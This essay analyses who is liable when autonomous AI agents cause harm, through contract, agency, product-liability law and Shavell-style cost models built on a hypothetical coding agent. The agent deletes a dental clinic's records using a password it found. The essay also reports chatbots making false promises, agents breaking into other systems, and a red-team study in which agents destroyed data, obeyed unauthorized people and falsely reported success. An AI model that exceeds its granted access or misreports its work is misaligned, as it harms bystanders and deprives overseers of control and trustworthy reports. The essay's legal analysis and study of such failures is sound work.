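Contract law settles this by statute, because businesses wanted to enforce orders that their computers placed. The Uniform Law Commission drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The act calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing, and a program can also form a contract with a human. According to the official commentary, the program is a tool, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters also anticipated software that would act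 "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

If the payroll company's agent buys $3,000 worth of storage from a cloud provider's sales program, the company cannot escape the contract by pointing out that no employee approved the purchase. It still has the ordinary contract defenses. If the agent ordered 3,000 servers instead of three, and the seller had reason to know this was a mistake, a court might cancel the order. Section 14 covers only forming contracts, so it does not help the clinic, which has no contract with anyone involved.

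A company may also have to honor a deal that it never authorized. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a deal made by a company's representative binds the company if the other party reasonably believed the representative could make it, and that belief came from something the company said or did. Suppose a retailer lets a chatbot quote prices on its sales page but privately instructs it never to offer more than 10 percent off. If the chatbot offers a customer 20 percent off, a judge who applied the doctrine to software by analogy could make the retailer honor the discount, because the customer had no way of knowing about the limit.

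A Chinese court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise to compensate a user. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang showed it the university's own information, it admitted the error and suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

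The court dismissed the claim. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI has no legal status of its own and so cannot make a binding expression of intent, and that the developer had not authorized the system to make one for the company. Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026 and notes that neither side appealed. It adds that Chinese courts now judge such claims by whether the provider was at fault.

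The Canadian and Chinese decisions share the premise that a chatbot is not a legal person. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* therefore held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statement, while the Hangzhou court found that nobody had made a promise. The outcomes differ largely because the two users made different claims. Moffatt sought compensation for money spent because of a careless statement, a claim that does not require a promise. Liang relied on the promise, and the developer argued that Liang had lost nothing.

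The airline's customer also had better reason than Liang to believe what the AI said. An airline's website is a natural place to learn about its fares, but few people would expect a software company to bet 100,000 yuan on the location of a university campus. An American judge could have rejected Liang's claim for that reason alone. The Chinese court's broader statement, that an AI cannot express a binding intention, is hard to reconcile with section 14 of UETA. The court's point about authorization is narrower and would not protect a company that had deployed an AI agent to make sales.

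### When the software's vendor is the representative

A court can avoid the question of whether software can be a legal agent by treating the company that sells it as the agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California did this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday argued that the employment laws did not cover it because it was only a software vendor.

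These laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates, a traditional part of hiring. It made no difference that software did this work instead of a person. Lin reasoned that companies could otherwise escape liability for hiring decisions by saying they had left them to someone else, or to AI.

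At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but whose customers, the employers, do not. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the screening. Lin concluded that if the law did not cover the vendor either, apparently nobody would be liable.

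Lin also explained that her reasoning does not cover vendors whose software takes no part in the decision. If an employer sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent. Workday's tools allegedly did more than apply the employers' criteria, since they recommended some candidates and rejected others. So a vendor becomes more exposed as its software takes over more of the decision, and it can reduce the risk by leaving the choice to the customer. The autonomy defense would create the opposite incentive, because a vendor could reduce its exposure by letting its software decide more.

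The order has limited reach because Lin decided only that Mobley's complaint could proceed, and she took its allegations as true. Her reasoning also depends on the wording of the employment laws, and the clinic has no similar statute to rely on.

### Strangers, and agents that exceed their role

Apparent authority does not help a victim who never dealt with the company. The clinic did not know the payroll company's agent existed, so it had no beliefs about what the agent was allowed to do. Comparing the agent to an employee works better here, because an employer's liability does not depend on what the victim believed. The payroll company might reply that deleting other people's databases was not part of the agent's role.

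Employers make a similar argument about their staff, often without success. An employee who is careless or breaks the employer's rules can still be acting within the scope of the job. Under the Restatement, the employer escapes liability if the employee was pursuing an independent course of conduct that was not meant to serve the employer at all. By that standard, the deletion was within the agent's role, because the agent was trying to free up disk space, as the payroll company wanted.

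The case would be harder if an agent broke into a stranger's cloud account and moved the payroll company's old files there. Doing so serves the assigned goal, but nobody would assign a technician to break into an account. A judge who looked at the purpose of the act would hold the company liable, while one who looked at the kind of work assigned might not. Judges have no settled way to choose between these approaches because the existing cases concern people, who have private motives.

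The answer affects which precautions companies take. Suppose a company could state in a document that its agent may delete only temporary files, and then avoid liability for any other deletion. It would have a reason to write strict limits but little reason to enforce them with access controls, which cost money and slow the agent down. If a judge calls the agent a tool, the company cannot argue that the agent exceeded its role, because a tool has no role. But the clinic would then have to prove that the company was careless. It could avoid having to prove this if the court instead compared the agent to an employee and accepted that the agent had done something wrongful.

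Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, and to hold a company liable for an AI's work wherever it would be liable for a human's. He argues that if companies could blame faulty AI for mistakes, they would have an additional incentive to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with it. The argument is sound but incomplete, because it does not settle Ramakrishnan's question of which human standard fits a general-purpose assistant.

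In England and Wales, a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, as quoted by Pinsent Masons. Much would depend on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision the company exercised or should have exercised.

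The words "of the kind" favor victims because they call for a general description of the event, which the clinic would prefer. The companies would have to show that nobody could have expected the agent to delete the wrong data, which is hard to believe of an agent with permission to delete things. They also could not reduce the damages much by blaming the clinic. English courts reduce damages when victims share the fault, but the panel's examples are users who ignore warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear, and the clinic was not using the agent.

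The panel is more lenient about deliberate misuse by outsiders. It thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for such misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented it but did not. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable. The panel's statement also lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable, as California's AB 316 probably does. The statement does not bind judges, and English courts have decided few cases about harm from AI.

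### Laws that require intent

Attributing the act to the company does not establish liability when the law also requires intent. In Mobley's case, Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed because they require only that a hiring practice harm a protected group disproportionately. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims about the same software. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the discriminatory effects, but under the case law that Lin applied, awareness of bad consequences is not intent. Lin allowed Mobley to seek to revive those claims if evidence of intent emerged.

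The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that if liability depends on intent, companies could gain immunity by using AI for work that people used to do. They propose judging AI systems by objective standards and holding the people and organizations behind them responsible. A court could presume that the system intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or the court could set intent aside and either require reasonable care or impose strict liability.

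Ayres and Balkin use defamation to explain why this need not be unfair. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs. A program cannot be afraid, so Ayres and Balkin would treat a defamatory chatbot like a badly designed product and ask whether the companies that made and supplied it did enough to reduce the risk of defamation. The Munich judges reasoned similarly when they gave less weight to an opinion that no human held.

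The presumption would change the outcome of some cases. If a court presumed that Workday's software intended its foreseeable effects, Mobley's intentional discrimination claims might have survived. In the false-invoice version of the clinic's case, the agent's deception could count as fraud although no human planned it. (The clinic may be able to recover the payment itself even now, because courts can order a company to return money that someone paid by mistake. It could not recover its other losses that way.)

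Legislatures punish intentional wrongs more heavily because they consider them more blameworthy. A company that failed to foresee a foreseeable fraud has been careless, and punishing it as if it had intended the fraud would be harsh. The proposal is therefore more convincing for compensation than for punitive damages or prison. It also revives the dispute about foreseeability, since the presumption covers only consequences that someone could have expected.

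Hacking law has the same gap, which became urgent after AI agents broke into other companies' computer systems in 2026. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified about it at a Senate hearing in the week of September 28. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ohm agreed that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but warned that neither civil nor criminal hacking laws are well suited to such actions. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires that a person intentionally access a computer without authorization.

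Someone who tells an agent to break into a bank has the required intent, but if the agent breaks in by itself while working on an innocent task, it is hard to find anyone who does. The Act lets some victims sue for damages, but it expressly excludes lawsuits for the negligent design of software, which would be the natural claim against a developer. AB 316 would not help, because a defendant does not need the autonomy defense when the plaintiff has to prove that a person intended the break-in and cannot. A victim could still sue for ordinary negligence, but would face the same difficulties as the clinic. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would avoid the problem by basing liability on the developer's precautions instead of anyone's intent.

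Regulators can more easily enforce laws that do not require proof of intent. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that it was not the time for new laws and that the agency would enforce existing ones. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he accused companies of describing AI agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability for outcomes they had caused. Ferguson said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

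Two years earlier, Ferguson had objected when the FTC penalized Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. In a dissent that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, he argued that a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid. In his view, the FTC was stretching its authority by punishing a developer because customers might use a general-purpose tool to deceive people. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC had canceled the order against Rytr.

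The two positions are compatible. In the Rytr case, Ferguson was not convinced that the FTC had shown an injury, and the tool's users would have committed any deception. A company whose own agent has already harmed people can make neither argument. Developers can still expect him to oppose penalties for releasing a risky general-purpose model before it has hurt anyone. His reading of Section 5 therefore gives them less reason to take precautions than the September remarks alone suggest.

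Ferguson's comparison with a tool also works best when the agent does what someone told it to do, and nobody told the payroll company's agent to delete the clinic's records. The FTC would have to argue that the company's own practice was unfair, for example because it gave the agent access to other people's data without safeguards. Even if the FTC won, the clinic might not get any money. The clinic could not bring the case itself, because only the FTC can enforce Section 5.

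## Product liability: when unexpected behavior counts as a defect

The clinic can bring a product liability claim without waiting for a regulator, and the agent's independence helps its case. The main issue is whether the agent was defective. If the agent used a stray password and deleted a stranger's records without instructions, the clinic's lawyer will present that behavior as the defect. A developer that answered "the AI acted on its own" would seem to support the clinic's claim, as a carmaker would by saying that the brakes had failed on their own.

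The developer's real defense is that the agent was not defective. Under American law, a product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's own design, as with a cracked bolt. This rarely happens in software because every copy is the same. The clinic would therefore argue that the agent's design or warnings were defective.

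### What ordinary users expect

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This wording seems to strongly favor the clinic. The foreseeability requirement applies to the use, and freeing disk space is an ordinary use of a coding agent. It would not help the developer to show that it could not predict what the agent would do.

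Judges keep the consumer expectations test narrow, however, as the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) illustrates. Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in a four-day-old Tesla with its doors open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into drive and hit her with it. She relied only on this test and lost. The judges accepted that people may not expect a toddler to be able to drive a car. But they reasoned that nearly every injury from a product is unexpected, so if surprise were enough to prove a defect, every product would be defective.

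Plaintiffs can use the test only when everyday experience leads people to expect some minimum level of safety. Bus passengers expect something to hold on to in a sharp turn, and nobody expects a car to explode while idling at a stoplight. The clinic would compare the deletion to the exploding car, while the developer would compare it to the toddler, as an odd chain of events involving a shared server and a forgotten file. The developer probably has the better comparison for now, because few people have experience with software agents that manage servers. That could change if such agents become common, since California judges have applied the test to airbags on the ground that they had become commonplace.

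A developer's advertising can also set the expectations that a jury later applies. If the developer advertises an agent as safe to leave alone overnight, the clinic will show the jury the advertisement. The test therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. Promising less takes little engineering work, but it prevents accidents only if customers respond by supervising their agents more closely.

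### Safer designs, default settings and warnings

When ordinary people have no relevant expectations, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits. In California, the plaintiff has to prove only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors can consider how serious and likely the danger was, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Florida puts more of the burden on the plaintiff, who must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

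The result can depend on which alternative the plaintiff proposes. Suppose 10,000 companies use the coding agent, and 1,000 of them run it on servers that hold other people's data. If each of those 1,000 causes the same expected loss as the payroll company, $2,000 a year, the total is $2 million a year. Requiring human approval of every deletion would cost $500 per customer, or $5 million for all 10,000 customers. A jury could reasonably accept the developer's decision not to require approval.

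The clinic's expert might instead propose blocking the agent from using passwords the customer did not give it. If this cost $300,000 a year and prevented nine-tenths of the losses, it would save $1.8 million, and the developer would struggle to defend its design. A developer therefore has good reason to look for cheap, targeted restrictions before a plaintiff's expert does. It also has reason to record which alternatives it rejected and why, although a plaintiff may use those records against it.

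Default settings matter too. Harcourt's car had an optional feature that required a four-digit code before anyone could drive it. She testified that she had not known about the feature and would have turned it on if she had. If she had not given up the risk-benefit test, she could have argued that Tesla should have made the code part of the normal setup. The clinic could make the same argument about an agent whose approval mode customers have to find and switch on themselves.

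Warnings cost less than any of this. The developer might tell customers that the agent may use any password it can read, and that they should not run it on shared machines. If the developer didn't mention a risk it should have known about, the clinic could claim a failure to warn, but it would also have to show that a warning would have changed what the payroll company did. A clear warning helps the developer defend against this claim and gives careful customers a chance to protect bystanders. It does much less for the clinic when the customer ignores it, because the clinic never sees the warning and doesn't control the server.

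### Benavides v. Tesla and the careless user

A Florida jury considered both design and warnings in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision, engaged. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and ran a stop sign in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

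Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator and was supposed to be watching the road, rather than claiming that the car had acted on its own. AI developers may find this argument more useful than the autonomy defense, because a customer has usually given the agent too much access or too little supervision. California's AB 316 still allows developers to argue this.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) allowed the design claims to go to trial. She explained that an injury can have several legal causes, so McGee's admitted carelessness did not make him the only cause. The plaintiffs' experts criticized Tesla in particular for letting drivers engage Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and for checking drivers' attention by sensing force on the steering wheel, which a distracted driver can supply with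 one hand. They noted that General Motors (GM) restricted its own system to suitable highways. Tesla replied that GM's system differed because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that industry guidance left the choice of road to the driver. Bloom answered that following industry standards is evidence that a product is safe but does not settle the question. Tesla's own expert had admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot as GM had restricted its system.

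Autopilot's penalty for inattention was also weak. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the system had locked McGee out 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the day of the crash. He could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and then back into drive. A coding agent that asks for approval but lets a user switch off all further requests with one click would invite similar criticism.

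In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla owed $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because a driver with McGee's share of the blame would have recovered nothing in most states, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains. The clinic is also a bystander, so it could collect the developer's share even if a jury mainly blamed the payroll company.

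Dividing the blame also weakens the developer's incentive. In the example above, the password block costs $300,000 and prevents losses of $1.8 million. If juries usually assigned 30 percent of the blame to the developer, the block would save the developer $540,000 in damages, so it should install the block. At 15 percent, the block would save only $270,000, less than it costs, and the developer might not install it. Customers would then have to prevent the accidents, and they may know less about the agent than the developer does. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but they require much worse conduct than an ordinary design mistake.

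Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. A Florida senator had tried to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups in support of Tesla, contains the main argument that such verdicts make products less safe. The groups contend that the jury punished Tesla for including one helpful technology without adding others that were uncommon in 2019. Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, for instance, might have made cars brake for phantom threats. They argue that companies will abandon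 new safety features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more.

This prediction comes from interested parties, who offer no data on what carmakers did after earlier verdicts. It has some force against the braking theory, since a court that ignored the drawbacks of a proposed design would encourage bad engineering. It is less persuasive about which roads Autopilot should work on, because restricting it to suitable highways would have meant offering less automation in places where Tesla's own manual warned against using it. A developer could likewise keep its agent but block it from shared servers, which would lower its activity level without removing any safety feature.

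### Chatbots, agents and the meaning of "product"

The clinic has a product liability claim only if the agent is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known American decision on AI, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued that product liability applies to tangible goods, not software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

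In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected that argument and let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A plaintiff could therefore use product liability to challenge how the company built the app, but not an idea that a chatbot expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) connects this to rulings on social media addiction, in which judges also looked at how a service's design functions instead of whether the service is tangible.

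The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which includes a statement from Garcia's lawyer, called the ruling historic. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, was more skeptical, suggesting that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope. The skeptical view better reflects the ruling's limited legal weight, because Conway decided only that the claims could proceed, and other judges need not follow her. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so no appeals court will review her reasoning.

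Google challenged the same theory in California on May 15, 2026, in a suit by a father over his son's suicide. According to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), the company argued that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. Like the autonomy defense, Google's argument relies on the fact that nobody wrote the harmful output in advance. AB 316 probably does not bar it, though, because Google is denying that product liability covers the output at all, rather than admitting the claim and blaming the AI.

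Google's argument is strongest when the only complaint is about what a chatbot said. A plaintiff can answer that although the outputs vary, the company chose the features that produce them, such as how the model responds to a user who mentions suicide and whether the app interrupts a dangerous conversation. The clinic's case is easier on this point because deleting a database doesn't express an idea, and the clinic can point to a lasting design feature that lets the agent use any password it finds.

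The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. Plaintiffs could bring claims over defective design and inadequate warnings, among others. They would no longer have to argue that software is a product, but they would still have to prove a defect.

### The EU's new directive

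EU law treats AI systems as products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, covers software whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. AI developers count as manufacturers, and so does any company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

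A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. Suppose the coding agent remembers earlier jobs and has learned from them that old configuration files often contain working passwords. The developer could not excuse the deletion by showing that the agent had not yet learned this when it was sold.

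Recital 32, in the directive's preamble, goes further. It would keep a company liable for any harm that results when the company designs a product that can start to act in unexpected ways. This nearly bars the autonomy defense, and it also covers part of the unforeseeability argument that California probably left alone. But recitals only guide judges in interpreting the articles, which still require a victim to prove a defect. A judge could follow the recital and still find that an agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

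The directive also changes how long a developer remains responsible. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defense if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was within its control. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. The developer must pay for harm that results from failing to supply necessary safety updates, although the directive does not itself require anyone to issue them. This gives the developer a reason to keep monitoring agents it has already sold. Liability normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, but a substantial modification, including one that results from an AI's continuous learning, starts a new period.

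The rules also ease the victim's burden of proof. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a judge can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the developer does not comply. This affects what developers choose to test and record. The judge must also presume a defect if the product violated a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a victim who faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect need only show that one is likely, without explaining how the AI works. Developers can rebut all these presumptions, so an accurate log of what the agent did and why could be very useful to them.

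Several arguments that help defendants in the United States are weaker under the directive. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by attaching warnings to it, so a developer would gain more from restricting the agent than from listing more risks. A third party's share of the blame also does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the *Benavides* jury had applied this rule, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation instead of 33 percent, and could only have tried to recover part of it from McGee afterward.

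Yet the directive would not help the clinic. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. Even a dentist who owned the practice personally could not claim for the patient records. Someone who kept family photographs on the same server could claim the cost of restoring them. A patient might also have a claim if a dentist gave them a dangerous drug because the allergy records were gone.

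Purely financial loss is also outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. Many business agents mostly handle money and company data, so the directive may change their developers' incentives less than its broad definition of a product suggests.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products remain under the previous directive, although a substantial update to an existing model may bring it under the new one. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. As of December 5, it was unclear how many had done so. A missed deadline could matter because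 a victim generally cannot rely on a directive alone when suing a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have done more for the clinic. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. A business that loses data or money must therefore rely on each country's ordinary law. Directive 2024/2853 still expressly covers AI systems, although the newsletter Hyperdimensional says that the EU's software liability rules do not apply to them.

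Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. One concern in that debate is that product liability may not cover harm that AI systems cause during testing, because the directive applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers disagree about whether to try again. A Green member defended liability rules by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

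### Whether foreseeability comes back

Critics can object that product liability doesn't really avoid the dispute over foreseeability. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, told readers that strict liability covered design defects, then published a correction. The American Law Institute's 1998 Third Restatement on product liability recommended judging designs by risk and utility, which Ball describes as closer to negligence. Florida's risk-utility test refers to "foreseeable risks", so the developer's engineer could again testify that the agent had never before searched old files for passwords. AB 316 would probably allow the same testimony in California.

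The objection is largely right about design cases in the United States, but some differences remain. Under California's risk-benefit test, the developer has to justify its design, whereas in a negligence case the clinic has to prove carelessness. Where the consumer expectations test applies, only the use has to be foreseeable. A developer that tested its agent carefully can also lose if the jury decides a safer design was worth its cost. The two kinds of claim differ less when the dispute is about a precaution that a careful developer would have adopted anyway.

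In the EU, foreseeability returns as a defense. A developer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the problem. The relevant period includes the time when the product was still under the developer's control, so if the developer updates an agent every month, a discovery made after the sale can defeat the defense. Florida law is more favorable to manufacturers because it judges a product by the state of the art when the company made it. Member states can remove the EU defense for particular kinds of products if they have a sufficient public-interest reason, and can keep existing rules that exclude it.

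Published research is making the defense harder to use for AI agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, file access and the ability to run commands on isolated machines. The agents took destructive actions on their systems and obeyed people who had no authority over them. One disabled its own email client while trying to protect a secret, and in several cases agents reported success when the task had failed. The test does not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for them and some agents had almost unlimited permissions. It does show that the general danger was discoverable by early 2026. The developer in the database case could still argue that nobody had found this particular flaw, or that every available fix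 would have made the agent much less useful. But it would struggle to persuade a judge that nobody could have known an agent with broad access might destroy the wrong data.

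## Economic models of care and deployment

Economists predict how liability affects a firm by comparing the cost of its precautions with the damages it would avoid paying by taking them. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished a firm's care level from its activity level. For AI, activity level includes both how many agents a firm deploys and how much freedom it gives them. A firm can take proper care with every agent and still deploy too many.

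Let *x* be the firm's spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and *H* the loss. A firm that always pays for the harm it causes will choose the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)H*. This sum is also the total cost to society, so the firm's cheapest choice is the best one overall. Now let *q* be the chance that the autonomy defense succeeds. The firm instead minimizes

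*x + (1 − q)p(x)H*

It pays the full price of its precautions but expects to pay for only part of the harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a company builds an agent and runs it on servers that hold the records of 100 clinics like the one in the database case. If the agent deletes the records, the clinics lose $10 million in total. Without precautions, the chance of this is 10 percent a year. Testing costs $200,000 a year and cuts the risk to 5 percent. Testing plus human approval of deletions costs $500,000 a year and cuts the risk to 1 percent. Assume for now that the company is strictly liable, can afford to pay, and faces a claim from every clinic.

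| Precautions | Spending on care | Expected harm | Company's cost at q = 0 | At q = 0.5 | At q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Testing | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | $450,000 | $300,000 |
| Testing and approval | $500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | $550,000 | $520,000 |

If the defense never succeeds, the company chooses testing and approval. If it succeeds half the time, the company only tests, and if it succeeds 80 percent of the time, the company does nothing. Approval is the first precaution to go because it is only just worth its cost. It adds $300,000 in spending and prevents $400,000 of expected harm, so the company pays for it only if *q* is below 0.25. Testing costs $200,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm, so it survives until *q* reaches 0.6. (A real company has more than three options, and might respond to a small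 rise in *q* by testing for a few days less.)

The defense also affects whether the company deploys the agent. At *q* = 0.8, running it without precautions costs the company an expected $200,000 a year. If the agent brings in $300,000 of revenue, the company makes $100,000 while the clinics expect to lose $1 million. If the company always had to pay, its cheapest option would cost $600,000, so it would not deploy the agent.

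Courts could in theory offset the defense by awarding more money when it fails. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that if injurers sometimes escape liability, setting damages at the harm divided by the probability of liability restores their incentives. For a $10 million harm, the award would be $20 million if the defense succeeds with probability *q* = 0.5, and $50 million if *q* = 0.8. Shavell has in mind injurers who are hard to catch, such as polluters who dump waste at night. Abolishing a bad defense is the simpler remedy, because it would be odd for judges to accept it in some cases and multiply the damages in others to compensate.

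### Negligence and the harm that care does not prevent

Most claims against AI developers in the United States will be for negligence, which makes a developer liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose judges and juries regard testing plus approval as reasonable care. A company that does both pays $500,000 and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. A company that only tests expects to pay $700,000 if it has no defense, and one that does nothing expects to pay $1 million.

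Negligence gives the company a stronger reason to add approval than strict liability does, because adding it removes all the company's remaining liability, including liability for accidents that approval would not have prevented. Full care therefore remains the cheapest choice until *q* reaches 0.4, compared with 0.25 under strict liability. At *q* = 0.5 the company only tests, and at 0.8 it does nothing, as under strict liability.

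The weakness of negligence is that it can leave the activity level too high. Even with full care, the clinics expect to lose $100,000 a year, and the company ignores this loss because it will not have to pay for it. It would therefore deploy an agent that earned $550,000, although the agent costs society $600,000. Shavell's 1980 paper gives the example of taxi drivers who drive carefully and so owe nothing for the accidents they still cause. Their fares leave out the cost of those accidents, so people take too many taxi rides.

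This problem grows with the harm that care cannot prevent. If the best available precautions left an expected loss of $600,000 a year, careful companies would leave strangers to bear all of it without compensation. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

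Courts also need more information to apply negligence than strict liability, under which they only have to measure the harm. A negligence court must also know what each precaution costs and how much it reduces the risk, and it will miss precautions it cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. The equivalent for a developer might be how hard its engineers looked for dangerous behavior before release. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to look harder even if no court would ever notice. If courts sometimes misjudge care under negligence, a company may also overspend on precautions to be sure of meeting the standard.

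Krook expects developers to argue that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. The accident model suggests that this argument should not excuse a missing precaution. Under this model, the company should require approval because doing so costs $300,000 and prevents $400,000 of harm. The agent's total usefulness matters when deciding whether to deploy it at all.

### How much AB 316 lowers the chance of escape

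In these calculations, *q* can stand for the chance that any argument about the agent's independence succeeds, whatever its legal name. As with the payroll company's $500 approval step, barring the separate-actor argument changes little if the company can still plead unforeseeability. If that plea succeeds as often as the barred argument would have, *q* does not fall.

Suppose the separate-actor argument has a 10 percent chance of success and the foreseeability argument has an independent 50 percent chance. The ban then lowers *q* from 0.55 to 0.5, and the company still only tests. But if the foreseeability argument has only a 20 percent chance, the ban lowers *q* from 0.28 to 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so a strictly liable company adds approval. A ban on a weak argument can matter, but mainly for companies that were already close to adopting the precaution.

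The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the bill could make a difference when an AI does something that its owner did not want and that nobody can trace to a human design choice. Those are also the cases in which a company can most plausibly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. If California judges allow that argument, as they probably will, *q* may fall least in those cases.

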